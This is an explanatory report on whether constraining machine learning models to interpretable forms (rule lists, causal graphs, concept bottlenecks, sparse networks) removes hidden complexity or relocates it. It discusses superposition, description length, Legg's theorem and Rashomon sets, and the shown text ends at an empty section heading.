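# Whether Constraining a Model to an Interpretable Form Removes or Relocates Its Hidden Complexity

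## What it means to constrain a model to an interpretable form

A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine a machine learning model's behaviour, and a large model has billions of these numbers. Some designers propose to make such models understandable by requiring the model, or some part of it, to be a short list of rules, a small graph, a set of scores with human names, or a network with very few connections. A form that people can read is an *interpretable form*, and whatever forces the model into it is a *constraint*.

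*Hidden complexity* is computation or knowledge that affects a model's outputs but that people cannot read from its interpretable form. Critics object that if a constrained model still does everything the unconstrained one did, the part nobody could read has probably moved somewhere the constraint doesn't cover. This report calls that movement *relocation*. Whether a constraint removes hidden complexity or relocates it matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model because of its form, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic tool or a regulator reviewing a credit score.

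### Learned models and why they are hard to read

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through *layers* of units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the products and a constant $b$, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With the ReLU, a neuron with two inputs computes $\max(0, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$. The result is the neuron's *activation*, which becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer produces the prediction.

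Training starts from random weights. It measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a batch of examples (the *training loss*), adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *Capability* is how well the trained model does its task, as measured by accuracy, prediction loss or success rate.

According to *decomposing language models into understandable components*, an explainer from the AI developer Anthropic, people know exactly what each neuron in a model calculates but still don't know why those calculations together produce the behaviour they see.

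A network would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, but many seem not to. One influential explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the colour red or the presence of a dog's snout. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are represented by three arrows of length 1 on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. Two neurons hold the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the sheet, and the amount of red is measured by how far the point lies along the red arrow.

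If only red is present, red reads 1 while green and blue each read −0.5, and a ReLU turns those two into zero, so the readout is perfect. If red and green are both present, the readout shows the right two colours, but each at 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every colour reads zero. So the scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since the neuron with the horizontal coordinate changes whenever any of the three colours appears.

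Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements through training alone. They gave a network five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between neighbours. A large network has a lot of room for this, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

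In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had relied too heavily on superposition. Cammarata re-examined a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now reads it as a detector of pointed shapes, which also responds to pool tables. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Other work from 2026 supports it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explanations built from plain neurons need no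 more parts than those built from the specially extracted features researchers had come to prefer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

If this holds up, an ordinary network has less unreadable computation to remove than the usual case for constraints assumes. The whole network still wouldn't be readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in the newspaper that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron, and that it is hard to guarantee a complete picture.

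### Forms that people can read

The simplest interpretable form is probably the rule list. A list for deciding loan applications might have three rules: if the applicant missed three or more payments last year, refuse; otherwise, if debts exceed half of income, refuse; otherwise, approve. The model consists entirely of these rules, and the first one that applies decides the case.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. In a tree for sorting patients, the first question might be whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150. If it is, the next question is about age, and if not, about chest pain. Each of the four possible paths ends in a recommendation.

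A causal graph draws variables as points and influences as arrows. Take three variables: whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the grass is wet. Rain has an arrow to the sprinkler, because people leave the sprinkler off in the rain, and both have arrows to the grass. Each variable also has a small table of probabilities. The table for the grass gives the chance that it is wet under each of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. The graph can be used to work out the effects of interventions, such as that turning the sprinkler on by hand changes the chance that the grass is wet but not the chance of rain. It also saves space. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 entries, while a graph in which no variable has more than three incoming arrows needs at most 80 numbers.

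But the arrows only show which variables influence which. The rule for combining the influences can take any form. Someone could replace the little table for wet grass with a neural network of a million weights, and the drawing would look the same.

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores human-named concepts, then predicts its answer from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes one that sorts photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A user can look up the score for black wings, overwrite it, and see whether the predicted species changes. The step from attributes to species is a single linear layer with 22,400 weights (112 × 200), each connecting one attribute to one species. The step from photograph to attributes is an ordinary image-recognition network.

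A designer can also keep the neural network but remove most of its connections. A neuron that takes input from a thousand others is hard to describe. If all but two of its incoming weights are zero, a person can find out what those two inputs carry and has a fair chance of working out what the neuron computes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

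### Three senses of transparency

These forms are not all readable in the same sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of "transparent" that people tend to conflate.

*Simulatability* means that a person can hold the whole model in mind and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction. The loan rules easily meet this standard. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the disagreement can only span a few orders of magnitude. The size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the work of using it. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million endings, yet any one patient passes through only twenty questions, so a doctor could check a single decision by hand without understanding the model.

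*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation by itself. Nobody can think about all of the bird model's 22,400 weights at once, but each one is easy to interpret if the attribute scores mean what their names suggest. Cammarata's argument about neurons also concerns decomposability. Lipton cautions that a model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fails this requirement, and that even a weight that looks intuitive can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

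*Algorithmic transparency* is about the learning procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on new data. Deep learning has no comparable guarantee. Such a guarantee is useful if a system will retrain itself without supervision, but it doesn't show whether anyone can understand the trained model.

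After distinguishing these senses, Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. To match a deep network that works on nearly raw data, a linear model often needs inputs that experts have heavily processed. Its weights remain simple, but the inputs they apply to no longer have an obvious meaning. Lipton doesn't use the word "relocation", but the difficulty has moved from the model to the preparation of its inputs.

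### Limits, penalties and explanations after the fact

Constraints also differ in how strictly they are enforced. A *structural limit* is built into the architecture, so the model cannot violate it. A *training penalty* is a score that the training process optimizes, and the model may score well without having the property the penalty is meant to encourage.

Gao and colleagues imposed a structural limit on connections by setting all but the largest weights in each layer's table to zero after every training step. Training therefore could not keep extra connections, even if they would have improved the model's predictions. If they had instead added a penalty for each connection to the training loss, training would have kept any connection that lowered the prediction error by more than the penalty.

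The bird classifier has both kinds of constraint, and it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other. Its structural constraint requires all the information the model uses from the photograph to pass through 112 scores. Koh and colleagues contrast this with models that predict from both the concepts and the original input. Those models have a *side channel*, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the interpretable form. Editing a concept score does not change what passes through the side channel.

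The *meaning* of the scores comes from a training penalty. In the version that trains both steps together, the procedure minimises

$$\text{species error} + \lambda \times \text{attribute error},$$

where the designer picks the number $\lambda$. Koh and colleagues settled on 0.01 for the birds. At $\lambda = 0$ the attributes drop out of training altogether. The layer would still have 112 slots, and someone could still print "black wings" above one of them, but nothing would have pushed that slot towards black wings. Even with a good penalty, a score can be accurate about wings and carry further information besides, a problem that researchers call leakage.

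Constraining a model's form differs from *post-hoc* explanation, which describes a model after it has been trained. The description might be a heat map of the pixels that mattered, or a small linear model that imitates the original near a single input. The original model still produces the outputs, so the description can be wrong without affecting them. Lipton warned that optimising such explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the concept scores are a stage in the computation, so changing them can change the output.

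Constraining the model during training can also change what we find in it. Koh and colleagues trained a standard bird classifier, then used simple linear readouts to predict the 112 attributes from it, and got about 9% of them wrong. Their bottleneck models got about 3% wrong. So the penalty reduced the error, at least on the kind of photographs they tested.

### A test for removal and relocation

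We can test whether a constraint removed complexity or relocated it by checking whether the readable part alone accounts for the model's outputs at the same capability. If it does, the constraint removed complexity, but if the outputs still depend on something unread, the constraint relocated it.

Gao and colleagues tested small groups of neurons and connections that they had picked out as responsible for particular tasks. When they froze every other neuron at its average activation, the model still did the task. When they deleted the chosen neurons and left the rest running, performance collapsed. The freezing test bears on relocation because a model that fails it depends on something outside the readable part. The deletion test rules out the possibility that the readable part could do the task but the model was actually using something else.

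Suppose the second loan rule instead refused any applicant whose credit bureau risk score is below 600. The list would be as short as before, and a person could still apply it by hand. But the complexity would be in an input, the risk score, which some other model computes. If every applicant got the average score, the list would presumably make much worse decisions.

Whether the bird classifier is interpretable varies with how much of it the claim covers. A table of weights is the whole computation from attributes to species, and it could be called readable as long as the attribute scores contain only what their labels describe. But the full computation from photograph to species also depends on an image network that nobody has read. A seller might describe either one as "an interpretable bird classifier", so the buyer has to ask which steps are readable.

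The phrase "at the same capability" also matters, because a model can become simpler by doing less. Suppose a bank replaces a neural network with three rules that make many more mistakes. Losing some accuracy to remove the network's complexity may be a good trade, but it isn't evidence that a readable model could have matched the network's performance.

Results will often fall somewhere in between. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a language model ran raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The strong activations that remained are also the ones that short written descriptions predict best. This suggests that the activations that are hardest to describe contribute little to the model's predictions on average. The average doesn't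 show whether they contribute a little on every input or determine the output on a few rare ones.

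## The argument that complexity must go somewhere

In 2022 Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed that AI systems keep much of their knowledge in graphs instead of in the weights of one large network. A commenter objected that this would only relocate the network's hidden complexity. Their short exchange covers most of the argument.

### Drexler's graphs

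Drexler called the graphs *quasilinguistic neural representations*, or QNRs. In a QNR, *embeddings* take the place of the words in a sentence, and a graph of any shape takes the place of the grammar that relates them. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network learns to represent something, with similar things getting similar lists. One node might hold the embedding of a protein and link to the nodes for the proteins it interacts with. Training, not a human designer, would produce the content.

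Part of the motivation was efficiency. Language models of the time had memorised telephone numbers, email addresses and the first 824 digits of pi. Drexler doubted that adjusting a trillion weights was the best way to store the 824th digit, and suggested that networks look such things up in an external store. DeepMind had just built a language model that retrieved passages from a huge collection of text and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, though it had only 1/25 as many parameters. Some of the knowledge in that system probably did move, from weights that nobody could read into readable text.

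Drexler also expected the graphs to be easier to interpret than a plain network, because separate embeddings and pieces of graph would tend to stand for separate things. Some entries would translate into English with a little loss, and others would need a diagram or a demonstration. In the worst plausible case, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but couldn't read what it contained about stars.

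Bayesian Investor's *QNR Prospects* (2022), a blog review of Drexler's longer report, gives rough rates for the improvement. In one giant matrix, a particular belief should get harder to find in proportion to the knowledge stored. In a graph of small parts, any one part should get harder to understand at most with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Going from a thousand concepts to a million would then make a belief in the matrix a thousand times harder to find, but a part of the graph at most twice as hard to understand. Neither rate was measured, and the reviewer warns that the subject was at the limits of their understanding.

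The embeddings are the weak point, because a drawing of the nodes and links doesn't show what they contain. Drexler stressed how much they can express, noting that an embedding of a face typically has around 100 numbers, which capture differences between faces that are very hard to put into words. At 16 bits per number, one such node holds 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text.

### "Conservation of computation"

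The commenter called the objection "conservation of computation". Written out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning system that is free to organise its knowledge in any way won't organise it as a simple graph of pieces that people understand.
2. The system's capability depends on that unreadable organisation.
3. A system that has to use simple graphs can still do everything the free one did.
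4. No readable organisation would have done the same work.
5. The constraint leaves some components free, and training will use them for anything that improves performance.

The commenter concluded that the unreadable computation continues in the free components as "implicit knowledge". This conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that no readable organisation would suffice. The commenter also expected constraints to become less useful as the training process becomes more powerful. Still, the commenter liked the graphs as a rough picture of what a system knows, good enough for broad interpretation but not for detailed guarantees.

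Complexity is not conserved the way energy is. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes 999 additions. Adding 1 to 1,000, multiplying the result by 1,000 and halving it gives the same total in three operations. The shorter method eliminates the other 996 operations rather than moving them elsewhere. Whether an unreadable computation has a readable replacement depends on the task, so anyone who argues that a particular model's complexity must have gone somewhere needs evidence about that task.

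The premise about how unconstrained networks organise their knowledge is also less certain than it was in 2022. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, these networks are at least partly made of pieces people can understand, though the connections among those pieces may still be too complicated to follow.

Drexler replied that the phrase "conservation of computation" was unclear, but agreed that the distribution of computation, information, learning and capacity shapes where knowledge ends up. Drexler rejected the picture of a single agent that must absorb all knowledge during training. Driving, cleaning a house and managing a factory are different skills, and separate components could learn them in parallel, each with enough resources for its task but not orders of magnitude more. Learning to drive doesn't teach a system quantum physics, and a component that needs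 physics could retrieve it from the shared store. Uninterpretable networks would still handle skilled action and fluent conversation, as a complement to the store.

This reply weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. The capacity limit is structural, so a driving network with room for ten million bits can't contain a billion bits of incompressible facts about physics, and a system that uses those facts has to get most of them from somewhere else. But a designer doesn't know in advance how much capacity driving requires, and any surplus leaves room for other things. Drexler also concedes that the skill itself stays opaque. An engineer may find the traffic laws in the store and still learn very little about why the car braked.

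### Whether matrices are the problem

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, argues that the format of knowledge has little effect on how hard it is to read, whereas Drexler's proposal assumes that the effect is large. The title mocks the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", which is common among writers on AI risk. Some of them, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, had suggested that AI developers look for something easier to interpret than huge tables of trained numbers. 1a3orn thought that the difficulty comes from what a model has to learn. An image network, for example, builds detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Text covers everything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist, so 1a3orn concluded that any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would contain an understanding of the whole world and would be very hard to interpret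 at first, whatever its components were.

1a3orn's evidence is that matrices are sometimes readable. Researchers had fully worked out a few small networks trained on narrow tasks. They had also found neurons for Pokémon and for Catholicism in larger networks, and had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These cases show that being made of matrices doesn't make a model unreadable. 1a3orn also predicted with high confidence that every alternative would be equally hard to read, but didn't test this, and the cases don't show it. Elsewhere in the essay, 1a3orn grants that format matters, arguing that networks whose neurons fire at irregular times, like those in a brain, would be much harder to interpret than networks that work in synchronised steps.

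Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, posed a similar dilemma about AI with human-readable source code in a comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). Either the source code contains the fact that tires are usually black, or it doesn't. If it does, it must also contain millions of similar facts, such as that some tires aren't black and that black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Nobody could realistically write all of this by hand, and the result would be too long and intricate to read. If the fact isn't in the source code, the code must define a learning algorithm that picks it up from experience. That algorithm may well be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and people still can't read what GPT-3 learned.

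Byrnes later asked whether a different format would help. If GPT-3's 175 billion numbers were replaced with 175 billion arrows in an unlabeled causal graph, a typical entry would be that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034. Such a graph is no easier to understand than a matrix. Accurate labels would help, though John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has argued that a label doesn't guarantee what a node refers to. Making the graph small wouldn't solve the problem either. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word for everything it knew about the world.

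One of Byrnes's readers pointed out an option that the dilemma leaves out. A learning algorithm could store what it learns in a *known format*, in which each concept is a separate record with documented uses, even if there are a billion records. People wouldn't have written the facts, but they would know where to look for them and what the system does with them. This is close to what Drexler wanted. Byrnes's example of the unlabelled graph shows that a graph alone doesn't provide such a format.

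Wyeth's essay concerns the hope that a beautifully written algorithm for intelligence would be safe. Wyeth suspects that a fairly short algorithm is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Wyeth argues this partly from today's models, in which a simple training procedure produces a complex network, and partly from compression. If a file still contains a pattern, a better compressor can use it to shorten the file, so a maximally compressed file has no patterns left and looks random. To the extent that learning is compression, a system that has learned a great deal should also look random from the outside.

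Compression removes the headings, repeated names and worked examples that make a manual easier to use. Past some point, shortening a model may therefore make it less readable, and a designer should expect a readable version to be longer than the shortest one. This doesn't imply that a capable model has to look like noise, because a designer can choose to accept the extra length. Wyeth calls the essay intuitive speculation with some mathematical support, and the strongest support is a theorem.

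### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved the theorem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). It is narrower than people have since claimed in online discussions, where they have cited it as proof that a powerful model can't be interpretable, because a predictor of complex things must be just as complex itself.

The theorem concerns infinite sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. The *description length* of a sequence $\omega$, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written $K(\omega)$, is the number of bits in the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… has a very small description length, since a program only has to repeat 01 forever.

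A *predictor* is a program that reads the first symbols of a sequence and guesses the next one. It *learns to predict* a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. It may make any number of mistakes before then, and use any amount of time and memory. The theorem is that, for every number $n$ and every predictor $p$,

$$\text{if } p \text{ learns to predict every } \omega \text{ with } K(\omega) \le n, \text{ then } K(p) > n - c,$$

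where $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on $n$ or $p$.

The proof builds an infinite sequence on which a given predictor always fails. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the symbols before it. For instance, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat. It guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. The result is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern in which the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

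A program can generate the bad sequence by running the predictor $p$ and flipping each answer. The flipping takes only a few extra instructions, so the description length of the sequence is at most $K(p) + c$. Suppose $p$ learns every sequence with a description length up to $n$. It doesn't learn this one, so this one has a description length above $n$. Therefore $K(p) + c$ is also above $n$, which is the theorem.

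Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact. Some predictor with a description length of about $n$, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of $n$, learns all the sequences up to $n$. It runs every program of length $n$ or less in parallel and follows one whose output matches what it has seen so far.

The word *every* is essential to the theorem, because a simple predictor can learn a single complex sequence, as a counterexample in Legg's paper shows. Suppose a random string of a billion symbols is followed by zeros forever. The description length of the whole sequence is about a billion bits, yet the predictor that always guesses 0 learns it, because it is wrong only within the first billion symbols. Slightly more complex predictors, still very short, can learn any sequence that repeats a block, however long and random the block is, because they can read the block from the sequence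 instead of containing it in advance.

A bird classifier only has to do well on photographs of birds, and a loan model on loan applications. Neither has to learn every pattern up to some level of complexity, so the theorem gives no minimum size for them. The theorem fits a large language model better, because the model picks up many kinds of pattern from the text a user gives it. Wyeth applies the theorem to this ability, and notes that the predictor is then the trained model, not the short algorithm that trained it. But even a language model fails on many sequences that have short programs, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it without a measure of how general its learning is.

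The sequences that force a predictor to be long are also unlikely to occur in practice. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. By the 400th symbol, that limit exceeds the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of all the computation in the history of the universe. So one short program could in principle learn any sequence our universe is likely to produce. It would be far too slow to use, because it tries all short programs for an exponentially growing time.

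One reply in favor of applying the theorem to real systems is that real predictors have to be fast. Legg notes that the proof still works if the measure of complexity takes running time into account, since flipping a symbol takes almost no time. Under that measure, powerful predictors must again be complex, but they can be complex by being slow instead of long, and a short, slow program is easy to read. In practice, a system's extra, less readable machinery probably serves partly to make it faster. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) concludes more broadly that there is no hope for an implementable algorithm powerful enough to learn any computable data.

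### Large but well organised

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who hopes to produce powerful models of the world in a symbolic language, accepted Legg's theorem when responding to it as an objection, but argued that a high description length doesn't make something a monolithic mess. Wikipedia's description length is far beyond what anyone can hold in mind, yet people use it easily because they can find the article they want and ignore the rest. The world also seems to divide into modules that people can study separately. Ruthenis didn't promise that the models would be easy to read, and compared the task to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

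In Lipton's terms, Ruthenis gives up simulatability for the whole model and keeps decomposability. This is a reasonable trade, and Legg's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem constrains a predictor's length, not its arrangement. An index also scales well, just as a balanced decision tree with a million leaves takes only twenty questions to use.

Wikipedia is a favourable example, however, because people wrote its articles for others to read, whereas a model's entries come from training and aren't written for readers. Looking up an article is also enough only when the answer is in one article, or a few. If a model's decision to refuse a loan combines small contributions from 50,000 entries, a reader could look up each of them and still not see why they added up to a refusal. The total size of the store therefore doesn't determine whether a reader can understand a decision. That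 also depends on how many entries a typical decision uses, which a designer can measure.

### What description length can establish

There is a version of "complexity must go somewhere" that is a theorem, and it takes one line. Divide a system into its explicit part, which people can read, and the rest. Anyone with a program for each part can join them into one program that reproduces the system's behaviour, so

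$$K(\text{behaviour}) \le K(\text{explicit part}) + K(\text{the rest}) + c,$$

where $c$ is the small cost of joining them. Suppose that no program shorter than ten million bits reproduces a system's behaviour, and that the graph its makers display takes 50,000 bits. Then the rest of the system contains at least about 9.95 million bits. No cleverness in training gets around this. It would be a decisive reply to anyone who claimed that the small graph was the whole model.

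The figure of ten million is hard to establish because no general procedure can compute a description length. Writing a program of a given length shows only that the description length is at most that number, and a network's parameter count gives the same kind of upper limit. A network with a million 16-bit weights has a description length of at most about 16 million bits, but the true figure could be almost anything below that.

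A network of that size could be trained to add two ten-digit numbers. If it always gets the sum right, a few lines of code can reproduce its behaviour by adding the digits in the last column, writing down the final digit of the result, carrying the 1 if there is one, and repeating this one column to the left. The description length of the behaviour is therefore at most a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Replacing the network with this code doesn't relocate any complexity, because the other 16 million bits were only a cumbersome way of doing a simple calculation.

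If the network makes mistakes, reproducing its behaviour exactly takes many more bits. Specifying a pair of ten-digit numbers takes about 66 bits and the wrong answer up to 37 more, so a list of 1,000 unpatterned mistakes takes around 100,000 bits, far more than the code for addition. But the objection is about a constrained model with the same *capability*, which doesn't need to reproduce the mistakes. Such a model can match or exceed the network's capability with much simpler behaviour. The inequality therefore has to use the simplest behaviour that is good enough, which is even harder to determine than the behaviour of one particular network.

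A telephone directory is the opposite case. If a million people are given random seven-digit numbers, each number takes about 23 bits, so any system that can reproduce them all contains at least 23 million bits, whether it stores them in a matrix, a graph or a printed book. No constraint can remove any of this information without losing some of the numbers. Yet a printed directory is readable, because the inequality only requires the information to be somewhere in the system, and it can be in the explicit part.

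Information that looks random can sometimes be compressed. The 824 digits of pi that a language model memorised look as random as telephone numbers, and storing them in a table takes about 2,700 bits, but a short program can compute them and any number of further digits. Knowledge about tires presumably falls between telephone numbers and pi, with a few general rules and a long tail of exceptions.

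Description length can also be low when a model is impossible to read. For example, if a network learns chess by playing against itself, the rules of chess, the training code and the random seed for its starting weights are enough to reproduce it exactly. The network therefore has a short description even if it has a hundred million weights. Running that description means repeating the whole training, and reading it gives little idea of why the network prefers one move to another. So a low description length doesn't prove that nothing is hidden, although a high one does prove that a small explicit part is leaving something out.

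### What can happen under a constraint

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and then replaces it with a system built around a causal graph. Several things could have happened to the network's complexity, possibly more than one at once.

- The new system may have lost capability. It misses patients whom the network would have caught, and some of what the network knew is gone.
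- The constraint may have removed redundancy. The graph predicts as well as the network did, it is small, its inputs are plain measurements such as temperature and heart rate, and nothing else affects the prediction. The network was then like the one that learned to add.
- The explicit model may have grown. The graph predicts as well as the network because it has 50,000 nodes. Everything is in the open, as in a telephone directory, and whether a doctor can use it depends on how well organised it is and how many nodes each prediction involves.
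- The work may have moved into the labels. A node called "inflammation" gets its value from another network, which responds partly to how many tests the nurses ordered.
- The work may have moved into the concept scores. The score for low blood pressure does track blood pressure, but small differences between 0.61 and 0.62 also carry information about the patient's age.
- The work may have moved into an unconstrained component. A second network reads the doctors' notes and adjusts the graph's prediction before anyone sees it.

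## Measuring the capability lost

The first check is for lost capability, because a model that performs much worse than the one it replaced may not have relocated any of the old model's complexity. The hospital would run its old network and its new graph on the same patients and count the sepsis cases each one missed.

Researchers should compare the constrained model with the best unconstrained model available, because matching a badly trained network proves little. Both models should learn from the same data and use the same amount of computation, or else a difference in resources will look like an effect of the interpretable form. The results also need error bars. If a model is right about 85% of 1,000 test patients, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points in either direction, so a one-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models patient by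 patient narrows the margin of error on the gap.

A large loss of capability doesn't rule out relocation, because a model can lose capability and still have some of its remaining computation hidden elsewhere. A small loss is compatible with both removal and relocation.

### Three rules for predicting arrest

The best-known case for expecting a small loss is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is limited to *structured data*, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or income. She found that, on such data and after ordinary preparation, logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and short rule lists often do about as well as deep networks.

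Rudin's main example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. The model predicts an arrest for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A learning algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

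With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included in the list. CORELS found the best possible list for the data in under a minute.

Rudin compared the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts and based on more than 130 factors. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. The list is also a clear example of an explicit model with no hidden complexity, because its inputs are age, sex and a count of past offences.

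But COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Experts designed it without any standard learning algorithm, and Rudin suspects that it would be readable if its owner published it. Matching it therefore shows that its extra factors added little accuracy, but doesn't show that the list is as good as the best black box. The better evidence is Rudin's report that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

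Rudin also objects to judging models on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then fixing them. This is a good reason to build a readable model but not quite a reason to deploy one, since the engineers could have trained a black box on the corrected data.

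### Why a simple, accurate model often exists

Rudin and colleagues have a theory of why simple models do so well. It starts from the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose loss is within a small margin of the best. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$, a best model $\hat{f}$ and a margin $\theta$, the set is

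$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(\hat{f}) + \theta\}.$$

With error rate as the loss and $\theta = 0.01$, the set of accurate models contains every model whose error rate is at most one percentage point above that of the best model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as the case where this set contains no interpretable model.

A large set of good models is likely to contain a simple one. Suppose a risk score has two weights, so that each possible model is a point on a plane, and the good models fill a disc. Call a model simple if both weights are multiples of 0.5, which a nurse could add up by hand. Every point on the plane is within about 0.354 of a simple model, so a disc with a larger radius must contain one. A smaller disc might not. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops this geometric argument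 for general classes of functions, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates the condition it needs, that simple functions can approximate the complex ones closely enough.

That condition gets harder to meet as models grow. With 100 weights instead of two, a point can be 2.5 away from the nearest simple model, so the guarantee requires a region of good models about seven times as wide.

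Noise in the recorded outcomes makes the Rashomon set larger. Suppose one model is wrong in 5% of cases and another in 10%, and clerks record 20% of the outcomes wrongly, at random. Measured against those records, the error rates become 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so with a margin of four points the weaker model now belongs to the set.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds an explanation based on how analysts choose models. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more between samples, so performance on the training data predicts performance on new data less reliably. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger fraction of the models in a simpler class are good, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will perform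 well enough.

Semenova and colleagues tested parts of this path on 12 real tabular datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels at random, repeating this 25 times at each noise level, and counted the good decision trees of limited depth. On average, the number rose with noise. Datasets that were hard to predict from the start, including the COMPAS data and a set of credit records, also had more good trees than the cleaner ones. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, without tight theoretical bounds.

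The theory fits Rudin's favourite applications well. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends partly on whether they find a job, which the data doesn't record. On this theory, the black box does no better than three rules because much of the outcome can't be predicted from the data, so its extra complexity improves its predictions little.

Simple and complex models can also perform about equally well on data with little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost every method does well. It also explains why copying a black box is harder than replacing it. A simple model trained on noisy records only has to match the records about as well as the black box does, while one trained to imitate the black box has to reproduce its particular answers, including arbitrary ones. So when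 a simple model imitates a network poorly, that is weak evidence that no readable model could do the same task as well.

### When a restriction costs accuracy and when it helps

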